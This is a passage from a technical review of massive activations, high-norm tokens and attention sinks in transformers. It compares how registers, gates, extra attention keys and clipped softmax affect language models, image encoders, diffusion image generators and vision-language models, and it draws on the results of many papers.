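### Whether the two accounts conflict

A high-norm token can be nearly constant and still contain a lot of information about the image. By Wang and colleagues' measurements of the giant DINOv2 model, the average high-norm vectors of two images are only 5.5 degrees apart, but with a norm of 434 they still differ by

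2 × 434 × sin(2.75°) ≈ 42

Ordinary patch vectors in this model have an average norm of about 58, so the part of a high-norm token that varies between images can be almost three-quarters as long as a whole ordinary patch vector. That is easily large enough to carry the class information that probes find.

It is harder to tell whether later layers can use this information. Normalisation divides a vector with a norm of 434 by about 7.5 times as much as one with a norm of 58, so the varying part becomes much smaller relative to the content of ordinary patches. A linear probe can compensate by learning larger weights for the relevant directions. An attention head could learn to do the same, but training would not push it to if the information is available from other tokens.

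This is another likely difference from language models. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, normalisation made the ordinary channels about 235 times smaller, so very little of their content reached attention. The corresponding factor in DINOv2 is 7.5, which suggests that high-norm patches in image encoders could pass on more information about their input than the first token in a language model does. However, this factor is based on norms at the model's output and may differ in earlier layers.

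Different tokens in the same model can also serve the two functions. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that generate images by gradually removing noise. The registers with the highest norms gave the lowest probe accuracy and had no meaningful attention patterns. Registers with moderate norms contained varied information about the image and attended to different regions. DINOv2 ViT-L seems to combine the functions more, since its high-norm patches predict the class almost as well as [CLS]. Probing each register of the giant DINOv2 model separately would show whether the one with massive activations contains less information than the other three.

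The evidence suggests to me that massive activations are constants in CLIP, that high-norm tokens contain global information in several encoders, and that models with registers rarely need this information to vary correctly with the image. It is still unclear whether large models without registers retrieve this information from their high-norm patches.

A more direct experiment would use the giant DINOv2 model without registers. Researchers could leave the massive activations alone and replace every other channel of the high-norm patches with its average over many such patches, starting at the layer where high norms appear. Performance on segmentation, depth estimation and fine-grained classification should then drop if the model retrieves stored information from these patches, but hardly change if they act as constant biases.

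The test would be more informative if it replaced the other channels with those from a different image. If a model given an image of one aircraft then identified the aircraft in the other image, it would be retrieving information from the high-norm patches. If its answers stayed the same, the information that probes find in those patches would probably have little effect on what the model does.

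## Do the same design changes remove them in both domains?

If massive activations have the same cause in language models and image encoders, a design change that removes them in one should also remove them in the other. Success in both is only modest evidence of a common cause, because the same change can fix unrelated problems. If a change works in only one, that is stronger evidence against a common cause, as long as both tests measured the same thing.

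The same design changes often didn't remove massive activations in both language and vision models. A change can remove massive activations, move them to a token where they do less harm, or remove attention sinks while leaving the massive activations in place. Most papers check only one of these outcomes.

### Extra tokens

Sun and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models with the same setup. One had the standard design, and another was trained with a learned "sink token", which doesn't stand for any word, at the start of every text. Both developed massive activations. GPT-2 normally has them only at the first token, so in the second model they probably moved to the sink token.

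Registers seem to work much better in image encoders. Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT-III-B, OpenCLIP-B and DINOv2 ViT-L with and without registers, which eliminated the high-norm patches in all three models. They also tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers in DINOv2 ViT-L, and one was enough to remove the visible artifacts from its attention maps.

However, the large values still exist. In the giant DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in register 3 regardless of the image. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that this model's registers take over most of the attention that would otherwise go to sinks at patches and [CLS]. So extra tokens don't remove massive activations in either domain. Moving them to registers is still useful in an image encoder, because high-norm patches lose information about their part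 of the image.

Darcet and colleagues measured what this is worth on four tasks. ADE20k is a segmentation test, scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, and NYUd tests depth estimation, where a lower error is better. The last column gives the percentage of images in which LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, located one correctly. Each cell gives the result without and then with registers:

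| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k | NYUd error | Objects found (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-B | 84.7% → 84.7% | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7% → 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 78.2% → 78.1% | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8% → 37.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 84.3% → 84.8% | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3% → 55.4% |

The gains are mostly small, except on object discovery, which depends on smooth feature maps. OpenCLIP got slightly worse at object discovery, even though its high-norm patches disappeared too.

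Retraining a model changes all of its weights, so these gains might not come from moving the high norms. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* largely avoids this problem, because Jiang and colleagues left the weights of DINOv2 ViT-L alone when they moved its high norms to an added token:

| DINOv2 ViT-L | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k | NYUd error | Objects found (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
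| Original | 86.3% | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2% |
| Trained with registers | 86.7% | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2% |
| Register added without training | 86.3% | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8% |

The edited model matches the retrained one on segmentation and comes close on object discovery. This is good evidence that high norms in the patches caused most of the difficulty on these tasks. The retrained model is 0.4 points better on ImageNet, but Jiang and colleagues note that it came from a separate training run, so the gap could be due to chance.

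OpenCLIP gained almost nothing from the same edit on ADE20k (40.2 to 40.3) or object discovery (30.8% to 30.9%). The edit had a larger effect when the [CLS] token's attention was used to separate an object from its background, raising the overlap score from 34.7 to 40.0 but lowering the share of correctly labelled pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%.

The nearest equivalent in language models is setting certain neurons to zero. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona et al., 2025) linked attention sinks to models' inability to keep repeating a single token, and proposed this fix for the neurons responsible. It doesn't move their activations to a new token, so it doesn't test whether a language model would work equally well with an added register.

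### An extra key and value in each head

The third GPT-2 model had no extra token. Instead, Sun and colleagues gave each attention head a learned key k′ and value v′ that are the same for every input:

Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′ᵀ]

The brackets mean that k′ joins the list of keys and v′ joins the list of values. For token t, the extra key gets the weight

p′_t = exp(q_t · k′ / √d) / (exp(q_t · k′ / √d) + Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i / √d))

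and the head adds p′_t v′ to its output, as in the earlier experiment with OpenCLIP.

All three GPT-2 models predicted text equally well, with a validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this score a perplexity, but it is almost certainly the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Only the model with the extra key and value had no massive activations. Its largest activations grew gradually from layer to layer, without the usual jump.

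But attention was as concentrated as before, and most of it went to the extra key, even in the first layer. The change removed the massive activations by moving the attention sink from the text to the extra key.

Sun and colleagues also tried three weaker versions in GPT-2, and massive activations appeared in all of them:

- They fixed k′ and v′ at zero. This gives attention somewhere to go but doesn't supply a constant vector.
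- They added a learned v′ directly to the attention output. This supplies a constant, but every token gets the same amount of it, and the head still has to distribute its full attention among the tokens.
- They added one learned number per position to the queries and keys. This raises or lowers the score between two positions by a fixed amount, whatever the tokens are.

The zero version also makes it harder for a head to do nothing. The extra key always has a score of zero, so with 1,024 tokens at equal scores, each token would need a score of about −9.9 for the extra key to get 95% of the attention. A learned key can score higher than the other keys. These failures suggest that GPT-2 uses massive activations both to absorb attention and to supply a constant, in amounts that depend on the query. Sun and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they tried the variants only on a small model.

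*DINOv3* (2025) tests two of these ideas on an image encoder with 7 billion parameters. Siméoni and colleagues trained four versions for 150,000 steps, compared with a million for the final model. One version had the extra key and value. Another used "value gating", following work on language models by An and colleagues (2025). Its formula matches that of the GPT-2 variant with v′ added to the output, and it contains no gate despite the name.

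| Version of the 7B model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k | Norms of patches at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.4% | 53.2 | High in the sky and other plain areas |
| Four registers | 86.6% | 53.0 | No high-norm patches |
| Extra key and value | 86.5% | 52.7 | Fewer high-norm patches, but some remain |
| Constant added to the output | 86.3% | 52.2 | No clear outliers, but higher norms in general |

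Siméoni and colleagues chose registers, which they describe as giving the best performance. That is true on ImageNet, but the unmodified model did best on ADE20k. The differences are small and there seems to have been only one run of each version, so the scores don't clearly favour any of them. The evidence on norms is also limited, because the paper shows distributions for only three images.

The extra key and value eliminated massive activations in GPT-2 but only reduced high-norm patches in the 7B encoder. Measurement could explain part of the difference, since a patch can keep a high norm after losing its massive activation. Model size could also contribute, since the encoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as a small GPT-2.

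Another possibility is that high-norm patches collect information about the image, which registers can also do but the constants k′ and v′ can't. This would explain why registers removed the high-norm patches more completely than k′ and v′ did. It fits less well with the evidence that encoders rarely need their registers to vary with the image. It also doesn't fit an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues switched off OpenCLIP's register neurons and restored its full accuracy with a constant key and value. But that experiment only shows that a constant is enough for a finished model to classify images, and training with one might not stop high norms from developing.

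Sun and colleagues argue that an encoder with registers is equivalent to one with an explicit attention bias. If a register's hidden state never changed with the image, its keys and values would be constants. The DINOv3 result suggests that training can still produce different results with the two designs. It would be useful to train a small encoder with the extra key and value and examine individual activations in its hidden states, as Sun and colleagues did for GPT-2.

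Registers had no effect on another kind of outlier in the 7B encoder. A few channels had very large values at every patch of every image, and these values grew with depth and during training. These outlier features resemble channel 927 in MAE ViT-L. Penalising them during training made the model worse, but removing them after training made little difference. The final normalisation had already learned to scale them down. A design change that removes high-norm patches can therefore leave large activations elsewhere in the model.

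### Letting a head do nothing

Softmax forces every head to distribute its full attention, so another approach is to change that rule. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) proposed two ways of doing this in *Quantizable Transformers*. Clipped softmax stretches the ordinary weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

weights = clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(scores) + γ, 0, 1)

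where ζ is at least 1 and γ is at most 0. With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, for example, a weight w becomes 1.03w − 0.03, so any weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. If 257 tokens have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.4%, and the head outputs nothing at all. Ordinary softmax can't do this, however low the scores are.

The other method is gated attention, which multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current hidden state:

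output = (A V) ⊙ σ(X W_g)

Here A contains the attention weights, X the hidden states entering the block, and W_g the learned weights of the gate. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A head whose gate is near zero adds almost nothing to the output, whatever its attention weights are.

Bondarenko and colleagues tested both methods on language models (BERT and OPT) and on a vision transformer. They report much smaller outliers in both domains, with little or no loss of accuracy. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the same changes work in both domains, because the same researchers applied them to both kinds of model. But the models were small, and we can't tell from the smaller outliers how many values still met the criterion for a massive activation.

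Gates have since become a common proposal for large language models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) put a gate on the attention output and describe the result as free of attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found largely consistent results in their 7B experiments, where input-dependent gates greatly reduced both the number of sinks and the largest activation.

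### Why gates may work differently in image encoders

Fesser and colleagues argue that image encoders have two kinds of sink, and that a gate can replace only one of them. In an "adaptive NOP" (from "no operation", a processor instruction that does nothing), a head puts its attention on a token whose value vector is near zero, so the head's output is also near zero. In a "broadcast", the sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds a multiple of that vector to every token.

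A head that attends mostly to one token can do nothing only if that token's value vector is short. Suppose the sink s gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The other tokens can contribute at most εV, so

|v_s| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink gets 95% of the attention, the output is no longer than 0.1 and no other value vector is longer than 8, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.53. The short value vectors that Chen and colleagues found at the first token of language models are consistent with this limit.

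Fesser and colleagues first produced each kind of sink in a toy model that read 32 random vectors. In one task, the attention head had to leave some tokens unchanged and act on the others. Tokens that needed no change gave 99.3% of their attention to a single token, while the rest gave it 1.2%. That token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens. Setting this vector to zero did not change the error, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500.

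In the other task, a two-layer model had to pick out one token and add a rotated copy of it to all the others. It learned to send over 90% of its attention to that token in both layers. When Fesser and colleagues replaced the token's value vector in the second layer with one from a different sequence, the output shifted towards the answer for that other sequence, showing that the sink carried information about the input.

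They then looked for both kinds of sink in the giant DINOv2 model. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, while sinks in deeper layers mostly had value vectors of ordinary length. Zeroing the short value vectors hardly changed the final patches, while zeroing the longer ones changed them a lot. But replacing a longer one with its average, or with the one from another image, did much less damage than zeroing it. So even these broadcasts seem largely constant across images, unlike those in the toy task. This supports the view that they act as biases.

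If this account is right, a gate should remove most sinks in language models, where the sink's value vector is usually short, but fewer in image encoders. Fesser and colleagues tested gates on a ViT-L that they trained for 50 epochs with LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. They also tried a "global pathway", which averages information from all tokens and adds it back to each one without using attention. A penalty discouraged attention from adding the same vector to every token. The table gives the average number of sinks per image and the scores on classification and two segmentation tests:

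| Version of ViT-L | Sinks with a near-zero value | Sinks with an ordinary value | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 21.2 | 60.1 |
| Gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gates, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 21.7 | 61.0 |

In ViT-L, gates eliminated sinks with near-zero values but made sinks with ordinary values about 40 times as common. In the 7B language model, gates reduced sinks overall. This seems to be a real difference between the domains, although the standard ViT-L had hardly any sinks to begin with. The count covers 368 heads (16 in each of 23 layers), so 0.25 sinks per image is less than one head in a thousand. Under a stricter definition, the standard model had at most 0.02 sinks with near-zero values, and the benefit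 of gating disappears. The increase in sinks with ordinary values remains under every definition Fesser and colleagues tried.

The comparison also has other weaknesses. Each version was trained only once, and the two models with the global pathway started with a different scale for their attention and feed-forward updates. The comparison also counts attention sinks, not massive activations. The paper's only evidence on large values is a comparison of token norms, in which both gates and registers reduced high norms.

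In a separate set of ViT-L models, with three runs of each version, registers raised the ADE20k score from 16.6 to 18.7, gates raised it to 18.6, and both together raised it to 20.0. If registers and gates did exactly the same job, adding the second should have helped less.

The global pathway may also help explain the DINOv3 result. In the toy broadcast task, adding the pathway wasn't enough to move the information out of attention, and the model kept using a sink until the penalty discouraged it. An encoder with an extra key and value might likewise keep using some patches as sinks because nothing in training discourages it.

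### The changes compared

| Change | Language models | Image encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Extra token, with training | Massive activations remain (GPT-2) | High norms leave the patches; massive activations move to a register in giant DINOv2 |
| Extra token, without training | No direct test | High norms move to the added token (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 ViT-L) |
| Extra key and value | Massive activations disappear, but attention concentrates on the extra key (GPT-2) | Fewer high-norm patches, but some remain (7B DINOv3) |
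| Constant added to the attention output | Massive activations remain (GPT-2) | No clear outliers, but higher norms in general (7B DINOv3) |
| Clipped softmax | Smaller outliers (BERT, OPT) | Smaller outliers (one small encoder) |
| Gates | Fewer sinks and a much smaller largest activation (7B model) | Lower norms, but more sinks with ordinary values (LeJEPA ViT-L) |

The result for training with registers is the best supported because it holds for DeiT-III, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, although the evidence for where the massive activations are located comes from one model. All the GPT-2 cells come from one small architecture. The two DINOv3 cells on explicit biases come from one shortened run each, and the sink counts for gates in image encoders come from one run with few sinks.

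Extra tokens and clipped softmax have broadly similar effects in both domains, which is consistent with both kinds of model needing somewhere to put unwanted attention. The explicit bias and gates seem to have different effects in the two domains, which would make sense if some sinks in image encoders do more than absorb attention. But the language results for these two changes include the largest individual activations, while the image results rely on norms and sink counts, so part of the difference may come from measuring different things.

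## What do image-generating transformers show?

Image encoders differ from language models in architecture and training as well as in the data they process. Image generators help separate these differences because some work much like language models, while others remove noise from a whole picture at once. Where attention sinks occur seems to depend more on how a model generates than on whether it handles text or images. The most studied large activations in diffusion transformers also look different from those in language models, because they occur at every patch.

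### How a diffusion transformer works

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some at each of several dozen steps, running the whole network every time. A diffusion transformer does this with patch tokens, usually from a compressed version of the image. Unlike an image encoder, it has to produce an output for every patch, and its inputs must include how much noise is left and what the picture should show.

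Adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN, supplies this information. A small network takes the time step and usually the prompt, and computes three numbers for each channel: γ, β and α. If x is a token's hidden state and F is an attention or feed-forward block, then

x̂ = (1 + γ) · LayerNorm(x) + β

x_new = x + α · F(x̂)

γ and β adjust each channel before it enters the block. The residual scaling factor α multiplies the block's output before the model adds it to the hidden state.

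### Large channels at every patch

In *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025) examined four diffusion transformers: PixArt-alpha, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), SD3.5 and Flux. Each had a few channels with far larger values than the rest, such as channel 676 in SD3.5 and channels 154 and 1446 in Flux. These channels were the same for every image, as in language models, but their values were large at all patch tokens. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses an older design, the U-Net, had no such channels.

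Gan and colleagues call these values massive activations, but they lowered the threshold from the roughly 1,000 times the median used by Sun and colleagues to about 100 times. The largest channel in SD3.5 averaged −44.5 across patches, or 212 times the median of 0.21. The two large channels in Flux averaged 40.7 and −31.6, or 313 and 243 times the median of 0.13. Neither model meets the original threshold.

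The minimum of 100 is harder to apply, because Gan and colleagues seem to have measured these values after LayerNorm. LayerNorm gives a vector with d channels a length of √d, so no value in SD3.5, which has 2,432 channels, could exceed about 49. If the values were measured after LayerNorm, channel 676 accounts for 44.5² / 2,432, or 81%, of a patch's squared length. Two patches with nothing else in common would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.81.

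This makes it hard to match points between images, such as the left ears of two different cats. Gan and colleagues tested this on SPair-71k, which counts a match as correct if it lands within about a tenth of the object's size:

| Features from Flux | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Raw hidden state | 29.9% |
| After AdaLN | 65.3% |
| After AdaLN, with the remaining large channels set to zero | 67.1% |

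DINOv2 scored 55.6% on the same test, so Flux's hidden states contain a lot of useful information that the raw comparison misses. LayerNorm alone barely affects cosine similarity, because it rescales all of a token's channels together. The gain must therefore come mostly from γ and β. But these adjust every channel, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from shrinking the large ones. Zeroing only channels 154 and 1446 in the raw hidden state would measure that more directly.

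### Does AdaLN create them?

The channels with massive activations also have the largest α. In *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show this for channel 810 of SD3. Its activations stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but grew steadily as the noise decreased, which suggests that they depend on the time step and hardly at all on the prompt.

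The correspondence test results also fit this. In a separate comparison on Flux, AdaLN gave 63.6% correct matches with both the time step and the prompt, and 60.9% with the time step alone. Using the prompt alone gave 20.3%, which is worse than the raw hidden state.

The large values plausibly come from α, since it multiplies whatever the block writes to a channel. But training might instead have increased α in channels that were already important. Setting α for channel 810 to a typical value would help distinguish these explanations. Even if the large value then disappeared, we wouldn't know whether large values require AdaLN, because a diffusion transformer trained without it might produce them in another way.

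If α causes the large values, the mechanism differs from the one in LLaMA2-7B, where the step-up block responds to a token's direction. In a diffusion transformer, α is the same for every patch, which would explain why every patch has large values.

### What happens when researchers remove them

In their October 2025 experiments, Gan and colleagues set the large channels to zero at every patch after one block and ran the remaining blocks as usual. The images kept their objects, colours and layout but lost fine detail such as hair and eye texture. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other channels had almost no visible effect.

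They also compared the altered images with the originals on four automatic measures. CLIPScore and BLIPScore measure how well an image matches its prompt, while HPSv2.1 and LAION-Aesthetics predict how much people would like it:

| Measure | How often the altered image won |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.2% |
| BLIPScore | 46.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 2.8% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 7.8% |

The altered images matched their prompts about as well as the originals but were almost always less appealing. This is good evidence that the model needs these channels, but weaker evidence that they are specifically for detail, because HPSv2.1 and LAION-Aesthetics scores would also be lower for images with bad lighting or odd colours. The evidence for detail comes mostly from looking at the images. It is also consistent with the activations in these channels growing towards the end of the process, when diffusion models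 fill in detail.

Zeroing a channel this large also changes all the others. If it holds 81% of the squared length, zeroing it makes the next LayerNorm enlarge every other channel by a factor of about 1 / √0.19, or 2.3. This could damage the image even if the channel held only a constant. Replacing the channel with its average, as Sun and colleagues did in language models, would be a better test.

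Gan and colleagues then used the damaged model to improve the original, a method they call Detail Guidance. At each step, they push the prediction away from the damaged one:

guided = original + w · (original − damaged)

where w sets the strength. In SD3 without the usual guidance towards the prompt, this raised HPSv2.1 from 21.84 to 28.65. But it also raised BLIPScore from 66.74 to 76.52, which is surprising if the channels affect detail and not content. Clearer images may simply be easier for BLIP to match to a prompt. When they added Detail Guidance to the usual guidance, BLIPScore fell slightly, from 87.01 to 86.32.

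*Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, by Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), extends these experiments to more models, including Flux2 and the Wan video generators. It also adds a numerical control for the choice of channels. Guidance based on random channels raised SD3's HPSv2.1 score only to 23.42, compared with 28.65 for guidance based on the channels with massive activations, so damaging a few arbitrary channels is unlikely to work as well.

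The 2026 paper isn't an independent replication, however. Mostly the same team wrote it, and it reports the same win rates for prompt matching as in 2025. Its guidance scores for SD3, SD3.5 and the original Flux are also identical to those from 2025, even though the method now weakens the channels gradually instead of zeroing them throughout.

The two papers from 2025 and 2026 also disagree on whether the large channels contain information about individual patches. The 2025 correspondence paper argues that they contain little, because their values vary little relative to their average. This is true of SD3.5, where the spread is 0.50 around an average of −44.5. But not every large channel is nearly constant. One in Flux has a spread of 8.50, compared with 3.16 for the tenth-largest channel. The 2026 paper finds that the large channels follow the structure of the image. Adding rescaled maps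 of them to the other features reduced the error in depth estimation from 0.231 to 0.220.

### High-norm tokens in image generators

Diffusion transformers, like image encoders, can have a few tokens with unusually high norms. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them, mainly in models that generate the features of a pretrained image encoder, which a decoder then turns into pixels. These tokens were in the middle layers and were less pronounced when the input was noisier.

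Some of this pattern comes from the encoder. SigLIP2 produces high-norm tokens, so a model that learns to generate SigLIP2 features has to reproduce them. But when Wu and colleagues used test-time registers to remove these tokens from the encoder's output, high-norm tokens remained inside the diffusion transformer. Those largely disappeared only when the team also trained the diffusion transformer with registers.

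FID measures image quality as a distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Adding registers to the diffusion transformer lowered FID from 5.89 to 5.33 with features from the SigLIP2 encoder. Registers also lowered it in two models that use no such encoder, from 16.05 to 14.47 in one that generates compressed images and from 30.34 to 23.14 in one that generates pixels directly.

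The improvements don't show that high-norm tokens were the problem in every model, because extra tokens can help in other ways. In the pixel model, tokens that carried information about the desired image lowered FID to 15.51, a much larger improvement than registers gave.

The high-norm tokens and the large channels could occur in the same model. A channel that is equally large at every patch makes all the vectors longer, so it wouldn't stand out on a map of token norms.

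*Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* adds registers from OpenCLIP and DINOv2 to a frozen generator, which improves FID slightly, from 20.5 to 20.1. This suggests that encoder registers contain information a generator can use, but it is little evidence about the generator's own activations.

### Attention sinks depend on how the model generates

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, with an autoregressive model, Infinity-2B. Like a language model, Infinity-2B generates its output in sequence, with a causal mask. It starts with a single token for the whole image, then adds finer and finer grids of tokens.

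The first token was the strongest sink in 37.5% of Infinity-2B's attention heads, compared with less than 0.5% in either diffusion model. FLUX.1's most common sink was the text token at position 7, which was strongest in 13.0% of heads. Other sinks were at the boundary between text and image and in the bottom-left corner of the picture.

Removing the sinks also affected the two models very differently. GenEval tests whether an image has the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. When Li and colleagues removed three common sinks from FLUX.1 throughout generation, its GenEval score fell only from 67.1 to 64.8. Removing the first token from Infinity-2B lowered its score from 64.6 to 11.4.

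The first token in Infinity-2B is also the only part of the picture that exists at the start, so the drop from removing it isn't all due to losing a sink. When Li and colleagues removed it only from the fourth grid onwards, the GenEval score was 62.9. The score on a benchmark with longer prompts still fell from 81.8 to 73.9, so later grids make some use of the token.

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) reports a similar robustness in SD3. At each step, Wu and Summa blocked attention to the token that received the most attention in each head (the sink). Over 553 prompts, this didn't meaningfully change how well the images matched their prompts or the images' predicted appeal. But it changed the images about six times as much as blocking random tokens did, so the sinks affect which image SD3 produces, though apparently not its quality.

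SD3's sinks were mostly at early text positions and almost never at the first position in the sequence. Image tokens appear to come first in SD3, so it differs less from language models than the first-position result suggests. Some of the sinks could be template tokens, which are the same for every prompt. *TSGate* (2026) cites work in which such tokens act as registers. FLUX.1 differs more clearly from language models, because its text comes first and the first text token is still rarely a sink.

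Diffusion models that generate text help to separate the method from the type of data. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that their sinks often move between denoising steps and that masking the sinks does little harm. The four combinations look like this:

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Sinks mostly at the first token; disrupting them can harm the output | Sinks move between steps; masking them does little harm |
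| Images | Sinks often at the first token; removing it early ruins the image | Sinks at text tokens, boundaries and corners; removing them does little harm |

In each column, the text and image models resemble each other more than they resemble the other models in their row. This suggests that where sinks form and how much they matter depend on the architecture and the method of generation, although Infinity-2B is the only autoregressive image model in the table. Some details do depend on the domain, since only images have corners. None of these studies checked whether the sinks had massive activations.

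Adding a register to FLUX.1 also had only a weak effect. Li and colleagues trained one added register with the rest of the model frozen, and it became the strongest sink in only 0.53% of heads. In OpenCLIP and DINOv2, an added token did take over as the sink, but Jiang and colleagues had also moved the register neurons' activations to it.

### Is this the same phenomenon?

The large channels in diffusion transformers are probably a different phenomenon from the massive activations in language models. Of the five regularities that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* lists, the only one they clearly share is that few channels are involved. They occur in all layers and at all patches. SD3 and SD3.5 have one main channel each, so the regularities about several channels rising together don't apply. In Flux, the two large channels vary by about 10% and 27% of their averages, so the ratio between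 them can't be nearly fixed.

The massive activations in image-generating transformers appear in a pattern closer to that of outlier features and the uniformly large channel in MAE. Like MAE's channel, they can't create attention sinks among the patches, because softmax cancels any contribution to the attention scores that is the same for every patch. In SD3, the large channel is at all the image patches, but the strongest sinks are mostly at text tokens. In language models, massive activations and sinks tend to occur at the same tokens.

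The high-norm tokens that Wu and colleagues found are more likely to be the same phenomenon, because they are few and registers largely remove them. Listing the largest individual values at these tokens would show whether diffusion transformers also have massive activations in the original sense.

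## What happens when a language model reads image tokens?

Vision-language models allow the most direct comparison between text and images, because one set of weights processes both. A vision encoder turns the image into patch vectors, a small adapter converts these to the language model's input size, and the language model processes the resulting image tokens in the same sequence as the words. Most of these models start from a language model trained only on text, called the base model. Researchers can run the base model on the same inputs to see what the visual training changed.

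Some vision-language models write massive activations into image tokens, using channels and weights inherited from their base language model, but more than half of the models tested so far do not.

### Two possible origins

A very large value in an image token can come from the vision encoder, whose high-norm tokens the adapter may pass on, or from the language model itself. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two cases. Only values that the language model produces can show whether its internal mechanisms work on images as they do on text.

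*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes any image token that enters the language model with a value of 100 or more in any channel where the base model has massive activations. A patch with a high norm in the encoder can still be included if its values in those channels are small at that point.

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already found image tokens with large values in the inherited channels. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, these tokens were mostly in the background, and their positions changed with the image but not with the question. When the image comes first, the question can't affect these positions, because the causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to later words. Kang and colleagues concluded that text and image tokens share a mechanism, because the large values appeared early and in the same channels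 for both.

### Ten models with massive activations and fifteen without

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 25 vision-language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, built on 18 different bases. They ran each model on 300 photographs and looked for image tokens that met the original criterion, with a magnitude of at least 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Ten models had such tokens. The last two columns give the layer that writes the massive activation, counting from zero:

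| Model | Base | Photographs with a massive activation | Layer for text | Layer for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 6 | 16 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-4B | 75.3% | 6 | 16 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | 69.0% | 6 | 19 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-8B | 61.7% | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 52.0% | 6 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-32B | 46.7% | 6 | 43 |
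| InternVL3.5-4B | Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 12.7% | 6 | 16 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-32B | 1.7% | 6 | 43 |

The other fifteen had no massive activations on any photograph, although all their bases have them in text. The highest ratio to the median among the fifteen was 877, while each of the ten reached at least 5,278 on some photograph.

The model that reached 877, LLaVA-1.5-7B, is a borderline case. Its ratio was between 500 and 1,000 on 294 of the 300 photographs, and Sun and colleagues' definition allows values "around" 1,000. Its massive activations in text are in channels 1415 and 2533, the same as in LLaMA2-7B. The layer that produces them also adds about 200 to an image token, so a weak version of the text mechanism seems to act on image tokens too.

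### How a looser criterion hides the difference

Kang and colleagues' criterion compares a token's largest value in the inherited channels with the root mean square of the same token:

φ = max |x_d| / RMS(x) ≥ 20

If D is the number of channels, φ² / D is the share of the token's squared length that comes from that channel. With 4,096 channels, a φ of 20 gives a share of 400 / 4,096, or about 10%. A token can pass this test even if every other token has an equally large value in the same channel.

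Ngnawé and colleagues found this in 21 of the 25 models, where 83% to 100% of image tokens passed, compared with at most 1% under the original criterion. In these models, the inherited channel behaves more like an outlier feature. Like MAE's uniformly large channel, it can't create a sink among the image tokens if its value is about the same at all of them.

The looser criterion does pick out a small group of image tokens, 1.3%, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model for which Kang and colleagues chose the threshold. But no single threshold works for all models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.5-13B both have 5,120 channels, yet the threshold would have to be at most 47.0 to catch a typical massive activation in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and above 58.7 to exclude every token in LLaVA-1.5-13B. Ngnawé and colleagues retested four of the six models that Kang and colleagues had studied, and none met the original criterion.

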